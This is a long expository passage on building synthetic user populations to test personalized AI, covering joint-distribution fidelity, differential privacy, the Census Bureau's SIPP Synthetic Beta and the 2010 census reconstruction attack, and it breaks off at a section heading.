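# Synthetic user populations for testing personalized AI: fidelity, privacy and utility

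## Why personalized AI is tested on invented users, and what they must preserve

A synthetic population is a set of invented person records that stands in for a real population. The idea comes from official statistics. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish artificial records, drawn from a statistical model of the real ones, so that researchers could study a population without seeing anyone's confidential answers. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, trace the field from that proposal to present-day generative models. AI developers have since adopted invented records to test AI systems. They give one record to a language model, which interacts with another AI system as that person, and they observe how the system responds. A language model used this way is called a synthetic user.

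Developers use synthetic users mainly to test personalized AI, meaning systems that adapt to a user's profile, history or stated traits. Chatbots with memory are the most familiar case. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory of past chats in April 2025, and in March 2026 Google launched a tool that moves a person's stored memories from other assistants into Gemini (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable Synthesis of You*). By November 2026, Gemini users could read and edit what the system remembered about them. *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) notes that this is one way to shape Gemini's responses. Two people who type the same question may therefore receive different answers, and a test from a blank account doesn't show what either of them would receive.

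The same answer can be safe for one person and harmful to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time questions about health and personal finance. Another model rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without any information about the user and then with a profile of 14 facts, such as income and debt, which professionals in health care or financial advice had written for the study. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With one, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for users of high vulnerability. Nobody checked the ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models in both domains. The gap remained when users included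 up to five personal facts in the question, although the score for highly vulnerable users rose to just under 4.

An average can hide this kind of gap. If nine in ten users receive answers that score 6 and the tenth receives answers that score 3, the mean is 5.7, which looks better than "safe".

Several obstacles make it difficult to test personalized AI on real users' records. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA restrict what companies may share, as do companies' own promises to customers (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Tabular Data*). The detail that makes a record useful for testing personalization also makes it sensitive. *Generating Synthetic User Populations via World Simulation for Privacy-Safe AI Evaluation* (Venkatanarayan, Liu and colleagues) therefore proposes building simulated people from aggregate, anonymized statistics and storing each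 one's simulated history in an isolated test account. Real records would have two other limitations even if privacy were not a concern. A sample of ordinary size contains few or no members of a rare subgroup, and a stored conversation records how a person replied to the old system, which may differ from how they would reply to a new one.

### The steps of a test

A typical test on synthetic users has five steps:

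1. The tester names a target population, for instance the adults who might use a health chatbot in one country, and draws records from a synthetic version of it.
2. A language model receives one record and a goal, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe together, and writes the user's side of the conversation.
3. The system under test replies, with whatever profile or memory it would hold about such a user, and the exchange continues for a set number of turns.
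4. A person or a judge model scores each conversation with the user's record at hand.
5. The tester reports the scores for each group, along with the number of users behind each score.

Kempermann and colleagues ran a shorter version, with single questions instead of conversations and three profiles for each level of vulnerability within each topic. Their design can show that groups fare differently, but not how many people belong to each group. They suggest census data as one way to extend the design.

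Researchers most often neglect the first and last steps. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 papers from leading AI conferences that gave language models invented personas. About 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and few compared social groups. In 60% of the papers, the interaction was unlike anything a real user would do, such as when researchers pasted a list of demographic traits straight into the prompt. On the first step, *MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a very large collection of simulated users, notes that "plausible individual profiles are not enough" for a collection that should represent a population. For example, a thousand convincing personas may still include far too few people who are both old and alone.

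### Marginal and joint distributions

Microdata have one row per person or household, rather than tables of totals. A marginal distribution describes one attribute, such as the share of people in each age group. A joint distribution describes several attributes together, such as the share of people who are both old and isolated. Each combination of those attributes' values is called a cell.

In a hypothetical population, 20% of people are 65 or over and 10% are socially isolated. Isolation is more common in old age, and 6% of the population are both older and isolated. Someone building a synthetic version with only the two totals might draw each attribute separately. This independence assumption puts the share of isolated older people at 20% × 10% = 2%.

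| Group | Real population | Independent draws | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, isolated | 6% | 2% | −4 |
| 65 or over, not isolated | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Under 65, isolated | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| Under 65, not isolated | 76% | 72% | −4 |
| All aged 65 or over | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| All isolated | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Both versions have the same marginals, so checking age and isolation separately would not reveal any difference. Raking, which reweights records until their marginals match official totals, would change nothing because they already match. Yet two thirds of the isolated older people are missing from one version. A test with 100 synthetic users would include two of them on average instead of six. About 13% of such tests would include none, compared with 0.2% if the proportions were correct.

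A standard measure of the discrepancy is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With p(c) as the real share of cell c and q(c) as its synthetic share:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |q(c) − p(c)| = ½ (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) uses this measure because it is easy to interpret. The share of any group made up of these cells can be wrong by at most the distance, which is 8 percentage points here. The error reaches that limit for the group that combines all the overrepresented cells. In the example, this group is the people who are either old or isolated but not both, who make up 18% of the real population and 26% of the synthetic one.

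The distance can still be low when a small group has almost vanished, because it counts every misplaced person equally, regardless of the size of their group. It is also a poor guide to comparisons within a group. Among people aged 65 or over, 30% are isolated in the real population and 10% in the synthetic one, so the distance within that age group is 0.20.

Fidelity is how closely a synthetic population reproduces the distributions of the real one. Utility is how closely conclusions from the synthetic data match those that the real data would give. *A review of synthetic data terminology for privacy preserving use cases*, by Frayling, Bharat and colleagues, found that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. However, fidelity is a property of the data, while utility depends on the question. The independent draws above give a perfect answer to "how many users are over 65?" and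 a poor one to "how many older users are isolated?". Turner and colleagues warn that a good overall resemblance does not guarantee a correct result in any particular analysis. In a test of personalized AI, the conclusion that matters is the assessment of the system, overall and for each group.

### Composition error and response error

A synthetic population can make test results misleading in two ways. Composition error occurs when the population has the wrong mix of people, as in the table. Response error occurs when a synthetic user has the right attributes but acts unlike the real people who share them. For example, a model playing an isolated 78-year-old might mention every medicine in its profile unprompted, whereas many real people would leave some out. The system being tested would then appear safer than it is.

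The two errors add up exactly. Let m(c) be the average score that real people in cell c would produce, and s(c) the average score that synthetic users in that cell do produce. The test reports Σ q(c)s(c), the true figure is Σ p(c)m(c), and the gap between them is

Σ [q(c) − p(c)] m(c) + Σ q(c) [s(c) − m(c)]

The first sum is the composition error. If scores run from 0 to 1, it cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is 0.08 in the example. That distance does not limit the second sum, the response error. The two errors can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a test may produce the right average despite both.

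Composition error and response error call for different checks. An official table of the joint distribution is enough to measure composition error in the attributes it covers, and reweighting the cells removes that error if no cell is empty. Neither step affects the responses within a cell. Song and Hong therefore call demographic alignment necessary but not sufficient for valid responses. Measuring response error requires a comparison with real people.

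Whether a tester can tell the two errors apart depends partly on which attributes the records contain. If the records omit isolation and older synthetic users behave too much like well-connected people, the tester cannot tell whether the population lacks isolated people or the model simulates them badly.

### Disclosure risk and differential privacy

Higher fidelity would reduce composition error, but it can also increase disclosure risk, the chance that released data reveal who a person is or a fact about them. This risk depends heavily on the generator's inputs. A generator that uses only published totals adds little risk, while one that learns from individual records may reproduce them. Turner and colleagues would reserve the word "synthetic" for the second kind and call the first "simulated", because the two need different privacy checks.

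A generator that copied the real records would produce data with perfect fidelity and full utility, but it would expose everyone in those records. Inspecting the output for suspicious records is a weak safeguard against subtler copying. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every record in a release to match at least k − 1 others, but Cormode and colleagues point out that a generator can meet it by printing each real record k times.

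Differential privacy avoids this loophole by placing the requirement on the procedure that produces the output. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, give the definition as follows. Let D be a database, let D′ be the same database with one additional person's record, and let M be a randomized procedure that turns a database into a published output. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set L of possible outputs and every such pair of databases,

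Pr[M(D) ∈ L] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ L]

and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the privacy-loss budget. It limits how much more or less likely any published result can become because one person's record is in the data. With ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 3 it is 20.

Pathiraja and Reiter translate this into a limit on what an outsider could learn from a release, such as whether a particular woman is isolated. If the outsider starts from the same odds whether or not her record is in the data, and her record does not change their beliefs about anyone else, then the odds they arrive at with her record in the data are at most exp(2ε) times the odds they would arrive at without it. The exponent is 2ε because the inequality applies once to a database in which she is isolated and once to a database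 in which she is not. The limit is a factor of 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and 7.4 for ε = 1. The research literature recommends values of ε below 1, although practitioners often choose larger ones.

The guarantee covers only the effect of including her data. If the release shows that 30% of older people are isolated, an outsider may revise their guess about whether she is isolated, and would have done so even if her data had been left out. The US standards institute, NIST, has issued guidelines to help organizations assess vendors who promise more, such as that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.

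Procedures usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so an agency can protect the count by adding a random draw from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε. The typical size of the noise, measured by its standard deviation, is about 1.4 people for ε = 1 and 14 people for ε = 0.1, however small the count is. In a survey of 1,000 people with 60 isolated older respondents, noise of 14 leaves a rough but usable figure. If three of those 60 also need an interpreter, the same noise makes that count meaningless.

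Privacy and fidelity therefore conflict most in small groups. One person is a sixtieth of the larger group and a third of the smaller one, so any procedure that describes the smaller group accurately must depend heavily on each member's record. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that privacy attacks succeed mainly where a generator has fitted its training records too closely, which happens disproportionately for underrepresented subgroups. Inventing extra members of a small group does not necessarily help, because *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) warns that the new profiles can be so close to the few real ones that they identify the real people. Suppressing rare combinations also reduces fidelity. Cormode and colleagues note that when there are only a handful of cases of a rare disease, changing any detail may hide an important pattern.

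How much privacy protection reduces the usefulness of synthetic users depends on what the developer is testing. Frayling and colleagues observe that fidelity can fall without any loss of utility when the task does not rely on the missing detail. Very crude records are enough to test whether an assistant handles long user histories without crashing. But testing how it treats isolated older people who need an interpreter requires accurate data on that group, which the noise added for privacy distorts most.

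## The SIPP Synthetic Beta: survey records replaced by multiple imputation

The US Census Bureau faced this conflict between detail and privacy in the early 2000s, when it tried to publish survey answers linked to tax records. Its Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks a sample of households about their jobs, income, families and use of government benefits. The Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration hold records of the same people's wages and benefits, in some cases for their whole working lives. Researchers who study retirement and disability wanted the survey answers and these records in one file.

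Such a file was difficult to release because the bureau had already published SIPP microdata. Someone who matched the survey answers in the two files could link a lifetime of earnings to a respondent whom the older file already described in detail. Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto (2006) recount in *Final Report to the Social Security Administration* that a committee from several agencies looked for survey variables it could safely add to the earnings records. The committee found too few to make a useful file and agreed to let the bureau experiment with synthetic data instead. The bureau produced the first version of the resulting file, the SIPP Synthetic Beta (SSB), in 2003 and released the most recent, version 7.0, in 2018.

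The bureau calls the confidential original the Gold Standard File. For the 2006 version, staff took about 125 variables from five rounds of the survey and used Social Security numbers to link each person to earnings since 1937, employers' wage reports, benefit payments, and dates of birth and death. They also had to hide which round each person came from, since the survey dates alone would help an intruder find the matching public record. They therefore gave everyone a value for every year from 1990 to 1999 and imputed the years the survey had not covered. By version 7.0 the file held about 783,000 people from nine rounds.

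### Rubin's proposal and partial synthesis

The method comes from multiple imputation, which Rubin developed for missing survey answers. The analyst fills each gap with several random draws from a fitted model, producing several complete files. The spread between the files shows how much uncertainty the gaps add, which would be lost if the analyst filled each gap with a single best guess and treated it as fact.

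Rubin's 1993 proposal extended this idea to confidentiality. It treats the answers of everyone the survey did not interview as missing data. A model fills them in, and the agency publishes random samples from the completed populations. *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) notes that because these are simple random samples, users can analyze them without survey weights, which correct for some people's greater chance of selection.

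Data of this kind are fully synthetic, meaning that no released record belongs to a respondent. Re-identification can still be a concern because a synthetic record can match a real person by chance, and *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) remarks that this person "will find little comfort in the data being synthetic". Partially synthetic data keep the respondents and replace only some of their values, usually the most sensitive.

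The SSB began as a partially synthetic file. The 2006 version kept the real values of gender, marital status, type of Social Security benefit and a few related variables, and replaced everything else. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* calls the latest version fully synthetic because the bureau replaced every value. But the bureau still built it record by record from the survey's own respondents, whereas Rubin proposed sampling from an imputed population. "Fully synthetic" therefore refers to two procedures that require different error calculations.

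### Sequential regression imputation

No single formula could describe how hundreds of variables vary together. The bureau instead used sequential regression multivariate imputation, which splits the joint distribution into a chain of smaller problems:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". If x₁ is age and x₂ is isolation, the second factor is the probability of isolation at each age. The equation is exact for any order of the variables, but modeling a factor too simply introduces errors.

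The procedure for version 7.0, which Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, describe, has four main steps:

1. **Order the variables.** Those that depend on nothing else, such as birth date, come first. In the 2006 version, Abowd and colleagues arranged the variables in a tree with nine levels, so that only people with a first marriage could receive a second.
2. **Fit a model for each variable on the real file**, with variables from earlier in the order as predictors. Staff used linear regression, logistic regression (for yes-or-no variables) or a Bayesian bootstrap, which resamples observed values within groups of similar people.
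3. **Draw the replacements.** The computer uses the fitted model to draw a random value for each person, but takes the predictors from that person's new synthetic record. This keeps the record consistent with itself. The draws also allow for uncertainty about the model's own coefficients.
4. **Repeat the process to make several files.** Version 7.0 has four, and earlier versions had 16.

In the hypothetical population from the previous section, isolation affects 30% of older people and 5% of younger ones. A generator that draws age first, then isolation at the rate for that age, will put 20% × 30% = 6% of people in the older, isolated group. This is the correct share, whereas independent draws gave 2%.

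### Combining results from several files

A user of the SSB runs the same analysis on every file and averages the results. The margin of error takes more work. Let m be the number of files and W the average within-file variance, which is the squared standard error that an analyst would ordinarily report from one file, averaged over all m. Let B be the between-file variance, meaning the variance of the m estimates around their mean. *Private Tabular Survey Data Products through Synthetic Microdata Generation* (2021) gives the total variance for partially synthetic data as

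T = W + B/m

For fully synthetic data in Rubin's sense, *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) gives his original rule:

T = (1 + 1/m)B − W

The rules differ because B measures something different in each design. In partially synthetic data, every file contains the same respondents, so W already captures the sampling variation. The rule adds only B/m, the noise from averaging a limited number of random draws. In Rubin's design, each file is a new sample from an imputed population, so the estimates differ both because the model is uncertain and because each file contains different people. The variation from different people is an artifact of the release and is about as large as W, so the rule subtracts W.

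Suppose four files estimate the share of isolated older people at 27%, 30%, 30% and 33%, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The combined estimate is 30%, W is 4 and B is (9 + 0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6.

| Treatment of the files | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Partially synthetic | 4 + 6/4 = 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Fully synthetic, Rubin's design | 1.25 × 6 − 4 = 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrongly pooled as one large sample | 4/4 = 1 | 1.0 |

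An analyst who stacked the four files and treated them as one large survey would claim more than twice the precision the data support. Rubin's rule can also produce a negative variance, which is impossible. If W were 8 instead of 4, for example, the result would be 7.5 − 8 = −0.5. Jerome Reiter later devised an alternative that cannot become negative.

According to *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, the partial rule applies to files made by the partial method, even if the agency has replaced every value. The bureau therefore recommended that SSB users follow a 2004 rule by Reiter, which also adds within-file and between-file variance.

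Neither rule accounts for bias. If the true share were 40% and the synthesis model pulled every file toward 30%, the four estimates would still agree, and the interval would run from about 25% to 35%. Making more files would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 40%. Likewise, repeating an AI test on several synthetic populations would narrow the interval without correcting a bias they share.

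### When the synthesis model omits a relationship

Bias of this kind arises when a user studies a relationship that the synthesis model left out. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people from the hypothetical population includes 200 older respondents, 60 of them isolated. Three of the 60 need an interpreter (5%), as do about 1% of the other 140, so the rate across all older respondents is 2.2%. If the model for interpreter need includes age but not isolation, it assumes that interpreter need is independent of isolation among older people and applies the 2.2% rate to both groups. The synthetic file will then have the right number of older people who need an interpreter, but on average only 1.3 of them will also be isolated, instead of three.

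Statisticians call a synthesis model and a user's analysis congenial if they rest on the same assumptions. Stanley and Totty note in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* that valid inference requires congeniality. If the synthesis model omits a relationship, that relationship looks weak or absent in the synthetic file, so the user cannot tell from the file whether it exists in the original data.

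A well-known method from labor economics shows how specific the omission can be. Economists want to know how much an extra year of school raises earnings, but people who stay in school longer may also differ in ability. One way around this is to compare people born in different quarters of the year. Americans born early in the year start school at an older age and reach the legal dropout age after less schooling, so quarter of birth shifts schooling slightly for reasons unrelated to ability. In the Gold Standard File, men born in the second quarter had 0.070 more years of schooling than men born in the first. In the SSB the difference was 0.005 years, too small for the method to work. The model for education included the birth date reported in the survey, but as a continuous variable, which can capture a trend across birth years but not a pattern that repeats each year.

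Users could not easily have predicted this because the bureau withheld many details of its models, so that nobody could reconstruct the original records or link the SSB to the public SIPP files. Stanley and Totty suggest that publishing more about the models would let researchers judge in advance whether a planned analysis is congenial, but that would weaken this protection.

### How closely synthetic results matched confidential ones

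Stanley and Totty ran the same analyses on both files and compared more than 500 statistics. They focused on earnings and covered over ten topics, including wage gaps, returns to schooling, minimum wages and disability. For descriptive statistics, such as means and medians, the median relative error was 8%. For regression results it was 24%, or 12% without one large set of estimates about disability insurance.

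Medians were the most accurate and were almost identical in the two files, both overall and for each demographic group. Means were less accurate, especially for highly educated people, because a few very high earners have a large effect on a mean and synthesis tends to alter extreme values. The SSB also reproduced the main trends in the gender wage gap and the rising pay advantage of college graduates.

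| Estimate | Confidential file | Synthetic files |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings with an advanced degree, relative to no high school diploma | 3.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Return to a year of schooling, simple regression | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Return to a year of schooling, using quarter of birth | 22.1% | 12.1% (not significant) |
| Return to a year of schooling, from changes in each person's earnings | 7.7% | 4.2% |
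| Effect of eligibility for the Vietnam War draft on later earnings | −11.4% | −11.7% |
| Effect of disability benefits on the chance of having any earnings | −28.2 points | −2.1 points |
| Change in teenagers' wages when the minimum wage rises by 10% | +4.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |

Two kinds of analysis did particularly badly. The first relied on outside data that researchers had merged into the file after synthesis, such as each state's minimum wage. The models had not included those data, so the synthetic earnings were largely unrelated to them. The second followed the same people over time. The bureau had modeled the level of earnings in each period rather than the change from one period to the next, so synthetic earnings fluctuated too much. For the typical person, the standard deviation of earnings over time was 42% higher in the SSB.

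These patterns are only a rough guide to any particular estimate. The two files agreed almost perfectly on the draft result, even though it depends on exact birth dates and on changes in each person's earnings, both of which caused failures elsewhere.

Checking one period at a time can also miss errors over time. The share of people with positive earnings in a given month typically differed by about one percentage point between the confidential and synthetic files. But the share with positive survey-reported earnings over a whole year was 68% in the confidential sample and 75% in the synthetic one. Stanley and Totty suggest this is likely because a single positive month is enough to turn a year without earnings into a year with some. If each of 12 monthly zeros had an independent 1% chance of becoming positive, 11% of people with no earnings would appear to have worked. Synthetic users' long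 histories could similarly be wrong as a whole even if each entry is plausible.

The SSB also had composition error in a group that matters for policy, people aged 30 to 61 who had applied for disability insurance. The synthetic sample contained 1,372,000 yearly observations of this group and the confidential sample 917,000, so the group was about 50% too large. In the synthetic data, the effect of benefits within the group was less than a tenth of the correct size.

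Stanley and Totty also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from the synthetic and confidential data. Of 94 regression estimates, 59 (63%) led to the same conclusion about whether an effect existed and in which direction. In 31 cases (33%), a statistically significant relationship disappeared in the synthetic data. Only two estimates showed a significant effect that the confidential data did not support, and another two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The SSB was therefore much more likely to miss a real relationship than to produce a false one. This is the worse kind of error for a safety test, because a missed difference between groups looks like equal treatment.

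The SSB's 95% confidence intervals were almost twice as wide on average as those from the confidential data, yet they contained the confidential estimate only 35% of the time. If random noise from synthesis had been the only difference between the files, the intervals would almost always have contained that estimate. Most of the discrepancy must therefore be bias, which the combining rules do not account for.

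The percentages depend on which analyses Stanley and Totty chose. They also treated the confidential file as the truth, although surveys and tax records contain errors. Both work for the Census Bureau and helped support the SSB, but they reported its failures in detail. They regard their figures as a lower bound for future synthetic data, because methods based on decision trees have since outperformed the regressions the bureau adopted in 2003. That is plausible for the general accuracy of the models, but a better algorithm would not help with data that users merge in afterward. Stanley and Totty also report that newer deep learning methods, including large language models, have not clearly surpassed decision trees for surveys of moderate size.

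### Running users' code on the real data

The bureau intended the SSB to be used with a validation service, through which researchers could develop an analysis on the synthetic files and then have staff run it on the confidential ones. From 2010, researchers could use the synthetic files and statistical software for free on the Synthetic Data Server at Cornell University. *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server* (Vilhuber and Abowd, 2015), a preliminary paper by the server's organizers, reports that it had 186 accounts by late 2015, including those of people using a second synthetic dataset, which covered businesses.

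The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the procedure. A researcher first makes sure the code runs without errors on the synthetic files, then submits it with a memo listing the results requested. Staff run the code on the confidential Gold Standard File, which researchers never see, and check whether the output could reveal anything about an individual. They release the output that passes, with the numbers rounded.

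Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan used the validation service in a study of married couples' incomes. Other data had shown a sharp drop in the number of couples at the point where the wife begins to earn more than the husband, but the SSB showed no such drop. The researchers requested validation, which found the drop in the confidential file. They published the validated result, and the bureau learned about a flaw in its models. But they had reason to doubt the SSB because they had already seen the drop in other data, and a researcher who had only the SSB might have concluded that there was no drop.

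Validation was free for researchers but took a lot of staff time. Employees vetted the code by hand, ran it and reviewed the output, and programs often failed because of missing files or incompatible software versions. A simple request could take as little as seven business days, but a complicated one took much longer. Each release also disclosed a little more about the confidential data, so the bureau limited how much output a project could receive. Vilhuber and Abowd counted requests only for the business dataset, where five of 79 projects had asked for validation by August 2015. In 60% of the requests, researchers wanted more output than the review board would allow. Some of the other projects may have been unfinished or only exploratory, but the count suggests that researchers did not routinely validate their results.

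In July 2024 the bureau introduced a new process in which approved researchers download the files and send in their code for validation. It still offered validation when it revised its instructions in July 2025. Stanley and Totty doubt that the original design could serve many more users, and propose automating parts of the review. They also discuss verification, which requires fewer resources because the agency reports only how similar the synthetic and confidential results are. It is uncertain whether the bureau will release new synthetic data, since a June 2026 order limits it to coarsening or suppressing data, as the Association of Public Data Users explains in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026).

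The agencies promised validity only for results that staff had checked. Without validation, they "make no guarantee of the validity of the SSB for any research purpose", a disclaimer the Census Bureau was already using in 2012. The bureau said it could not compare every relationship in the synthetic files with the real one, and urged researchers not to publish unvalidated results.

An AI developer who wanted the same assurance would need a partner with access to real records. Even then, a file of earnings and benefits does not show how the people in it would talk to a chatbot, so the developer still could not use it to measure the response error.

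## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on statistical noise

The Census Bureau long treated tables as safer than microdata because totals seemed to conceal individuals. After the 2010 census, it published tables for individual census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which have only one resident. Besides aggregation, its main protection was swapping, in which staff exchanged the locations of some similar households. The bureau considered the swapped records too risky to release. It published microdata for only a tenth of the population, without identifying any area with fewer than 100,000 people.

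Census Bureau researchers later reconstructed microdata from the tables. Their result led the bureau to add random noise to almost every count in the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned such noise. The dispute matters to developers who build synthetic users from official data, because each method of protecting privacy distorts or removes small groups differently.

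### Turning tables back into records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attack worked. The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. The researchers used 34 sets of tables, which covered block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each count in a table is a sum over individual records, so it gives an equation that the unknown records must satisfy. Optimization software searched for a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

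One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables showed four White and 12 Black residents, none of them Hispanic, along with the number of men and women in each age group. Only one set of 16 records fits all these counts. It includes only one man aged 67 to 69, who is White. Anyone who knew that a man of that age lived on the block could therefore work out the race and ethnicity in his census record.

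An attacker can check such a reconstruction without seeing confidential data. For each block, the researchers calculated how much two sets of records could differ while still fitting the published tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, the two sets could not differ at all, so the reconstruction had to match the bureau's swapped file exactly, with age in 38 groups. These blocks were smaller than average and held 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Nationwide, any reconstruction that fitted the tables could be wrong about at most 20.1% of records. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people with certain matches fell to 83 million, so each additional table exposes more people, even if it looks harmless by itself.

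Reconstructed records have no names. To identify people, an attacker matches the records by block, sex and age to a file that has names, then adds each record's race and ethnicity to the matching named record. The commercial files available around 2010 were poor for this purpose, as only 37% of their usable records agreed with a census record on person, block, sex and age group. The researchers therefore also simulated a better-informed attacker, whose information on block, sex and age came from the census itself.

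In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, 3.4 million people were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. An attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Some inferences were wrong because the attack recovers the swapped records, which differ in places from people's real answers.

### How much of the matching was chance

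Critics focused on an earlier version of the experiment. *Equitable differential privacy* reports that 46% of the population matched exactly on all five variables, and 71% matched if age could be off by a year. It calls these matches re-identifications, but at that stage the researchers had only compared reconstructed records with confidential ones and had not attached names.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the bureau had run a trial without a control group. They generated people at random and found that about 53% had the same age and sex as somebody in their block. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct about 78% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 41%, not far below the bureau's 46%.

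Abowd and colleagues reply that this comparison can match the same person more than once. If a random generator places three 30-year-old men in a block that has only one, all three can match him. The bureau's procedure removes a record after matching it, so it would count one match and two failures.

Their other reply matters more for small groups. Guessing the most common race in each block is right for most people, but its accuracy is zero for the 3.4 million people whose race differs from it, compared with 95% for the attack. Chance may therefore explain much of the overall match rate, as Ruggles and Van Riper argue, but it cannot explain the results for the people most at risk.

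Another objection, from Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), is that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each could give a respondent a different identity. The later calculation rules this out for the race, ethnicity, sex and age group of the 97 million people whose matches are certain, but the objection could still partly apply in other blocks. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) adds that, for most blocks, reconstruction only requires looking up a few tables. Abowd and colleagues agree that small blocks are easy to reconstruct, but they find this more concerning because more people could carry out the attack.

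*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a critical history of census privacy, points out that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from census data. The absence of such a case is relevant to how urgently the bureau needed to act. It is weaker evidence that the tables were safe, because a successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack.

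### How the TopDown algorithm works

The bureau had been discussing differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a publication, since 2016. Its system for the 2020 census uses a procedure called TopDown, which has five main steps:

1. **Count people in detailed cells.** For the data that states use to redraw voting districts, the cells combine type of residence, adult or child, Hispanic or not, and 63 combinations of races. This gives 2,016 cells for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block.
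2. **Add random noise** to the counts at every level, and to selected totals.
3. **Correct the national table.** The software finds whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts, contain no negatives and add up correctly.
4. **Work downward.** It corrects the state tables in the same way, while forcing them to add up to the national table. It then repeats this at each lower level until it reaches the blocks.
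5. **Convert the final counts into records**, one for each person, and produce the published tables from them.

The official tables for 2020 describe an artificial population of about 331 million people. State population totals are exact, but counts below that level contain noise.

Working downward prevents small errors from accumulating. Suppose a state has 100,000 blocks and the noise in each block's count of a racial group has a standard deviation of 2.8 people. If the bureau added up the blocks to get the state's count, the standard deviation would be 2.8 × √100,000, or about 890 people. If it measures the state separately with the same amount of noise, the standard deviation is only 2.8 people, and the correction then makes the block counts add up to the state's count.

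Measurements at each geographic level use part of the privacy-loss budget. For the person records in the redistricting data, the bureau assigned 35% of the budget to states, 31% to block groups, 17% to tracts, 11% to counties, 4% to blocks and 3% to the nation. It accepted less accurate figures for single blocks because it expected users to combine blocks into larger areas.

These percentages refer to a version of the budget designed for the bureau's discrete Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. This noise suits a census because extreme values are rare and many measurements can share a budget more efficiently. Splitting a budget equally among six levels makes the noise at each level six times larger with Laplace noise, but only √6, or about 2.4, times larger under the accounting rules for Gaussian noise.

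The bureau set a large total budget for the person records in the redistricting data, with ε at 17.14, while researchers usually recommend values below 1. Since exp(17.14) is about 28 million, the formal limit on what an attacker could learn is very loose. Tests provide stronger evidence for the system. Abowd and colleagues found that it defended against reconstruction-based attacks, and that the alternatives they studied either failed to do so or damaged the data too much for redistricting.

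### Noise and small counts

Laplace noise makes the arithmetic simple, although the census did not use it. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, whatever the size of the group. If the software sets negative results to zero, the average count for a cell of true size n is n + exp(−n/2).

| True count | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the count | Average published count when negatives become zero |
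|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 40% | 7.0 |
| 60 | 5% | 60.0 |
| 7,000 | 0.04% | 7,000.0 |

An empty cell gains one person on average because half of the random draws are negative and become zero, while the positive half average two people. The noise is unbiased, so this bias comes entirely from the requirement that a count cannot be negative.

If the total is fixed, people added to one group must be taken from another. For example, a town might have 100 residents who all belong to one racial group, and no members of 20 other groups. Noise will give some of the empty groups positive counts. TopDown then uses least squares, which finds the allowed table closest to the noisy one. In this example, it subtracts the same amount from every count, stopping at zero, until the total is 100 again. On average, this moves about four people from the real group into the empty ones,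 so the town looks more diverse than it is, even though its total population is correct.

An error of four people is small for one town, but it has the same direction in every similar town, so adding towns together does not remove it. Across 1,000 such towns, the published tables would contain about 4,000 people in groups that have no members there. TopDown limits this problem by also measuring larger areas directly and making the towns' counts agree with the more accurate county or state figure. However, the software still cannot use that figure to determine which towns the real members of a small group live in.

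### Measured errors and the bureau's answers

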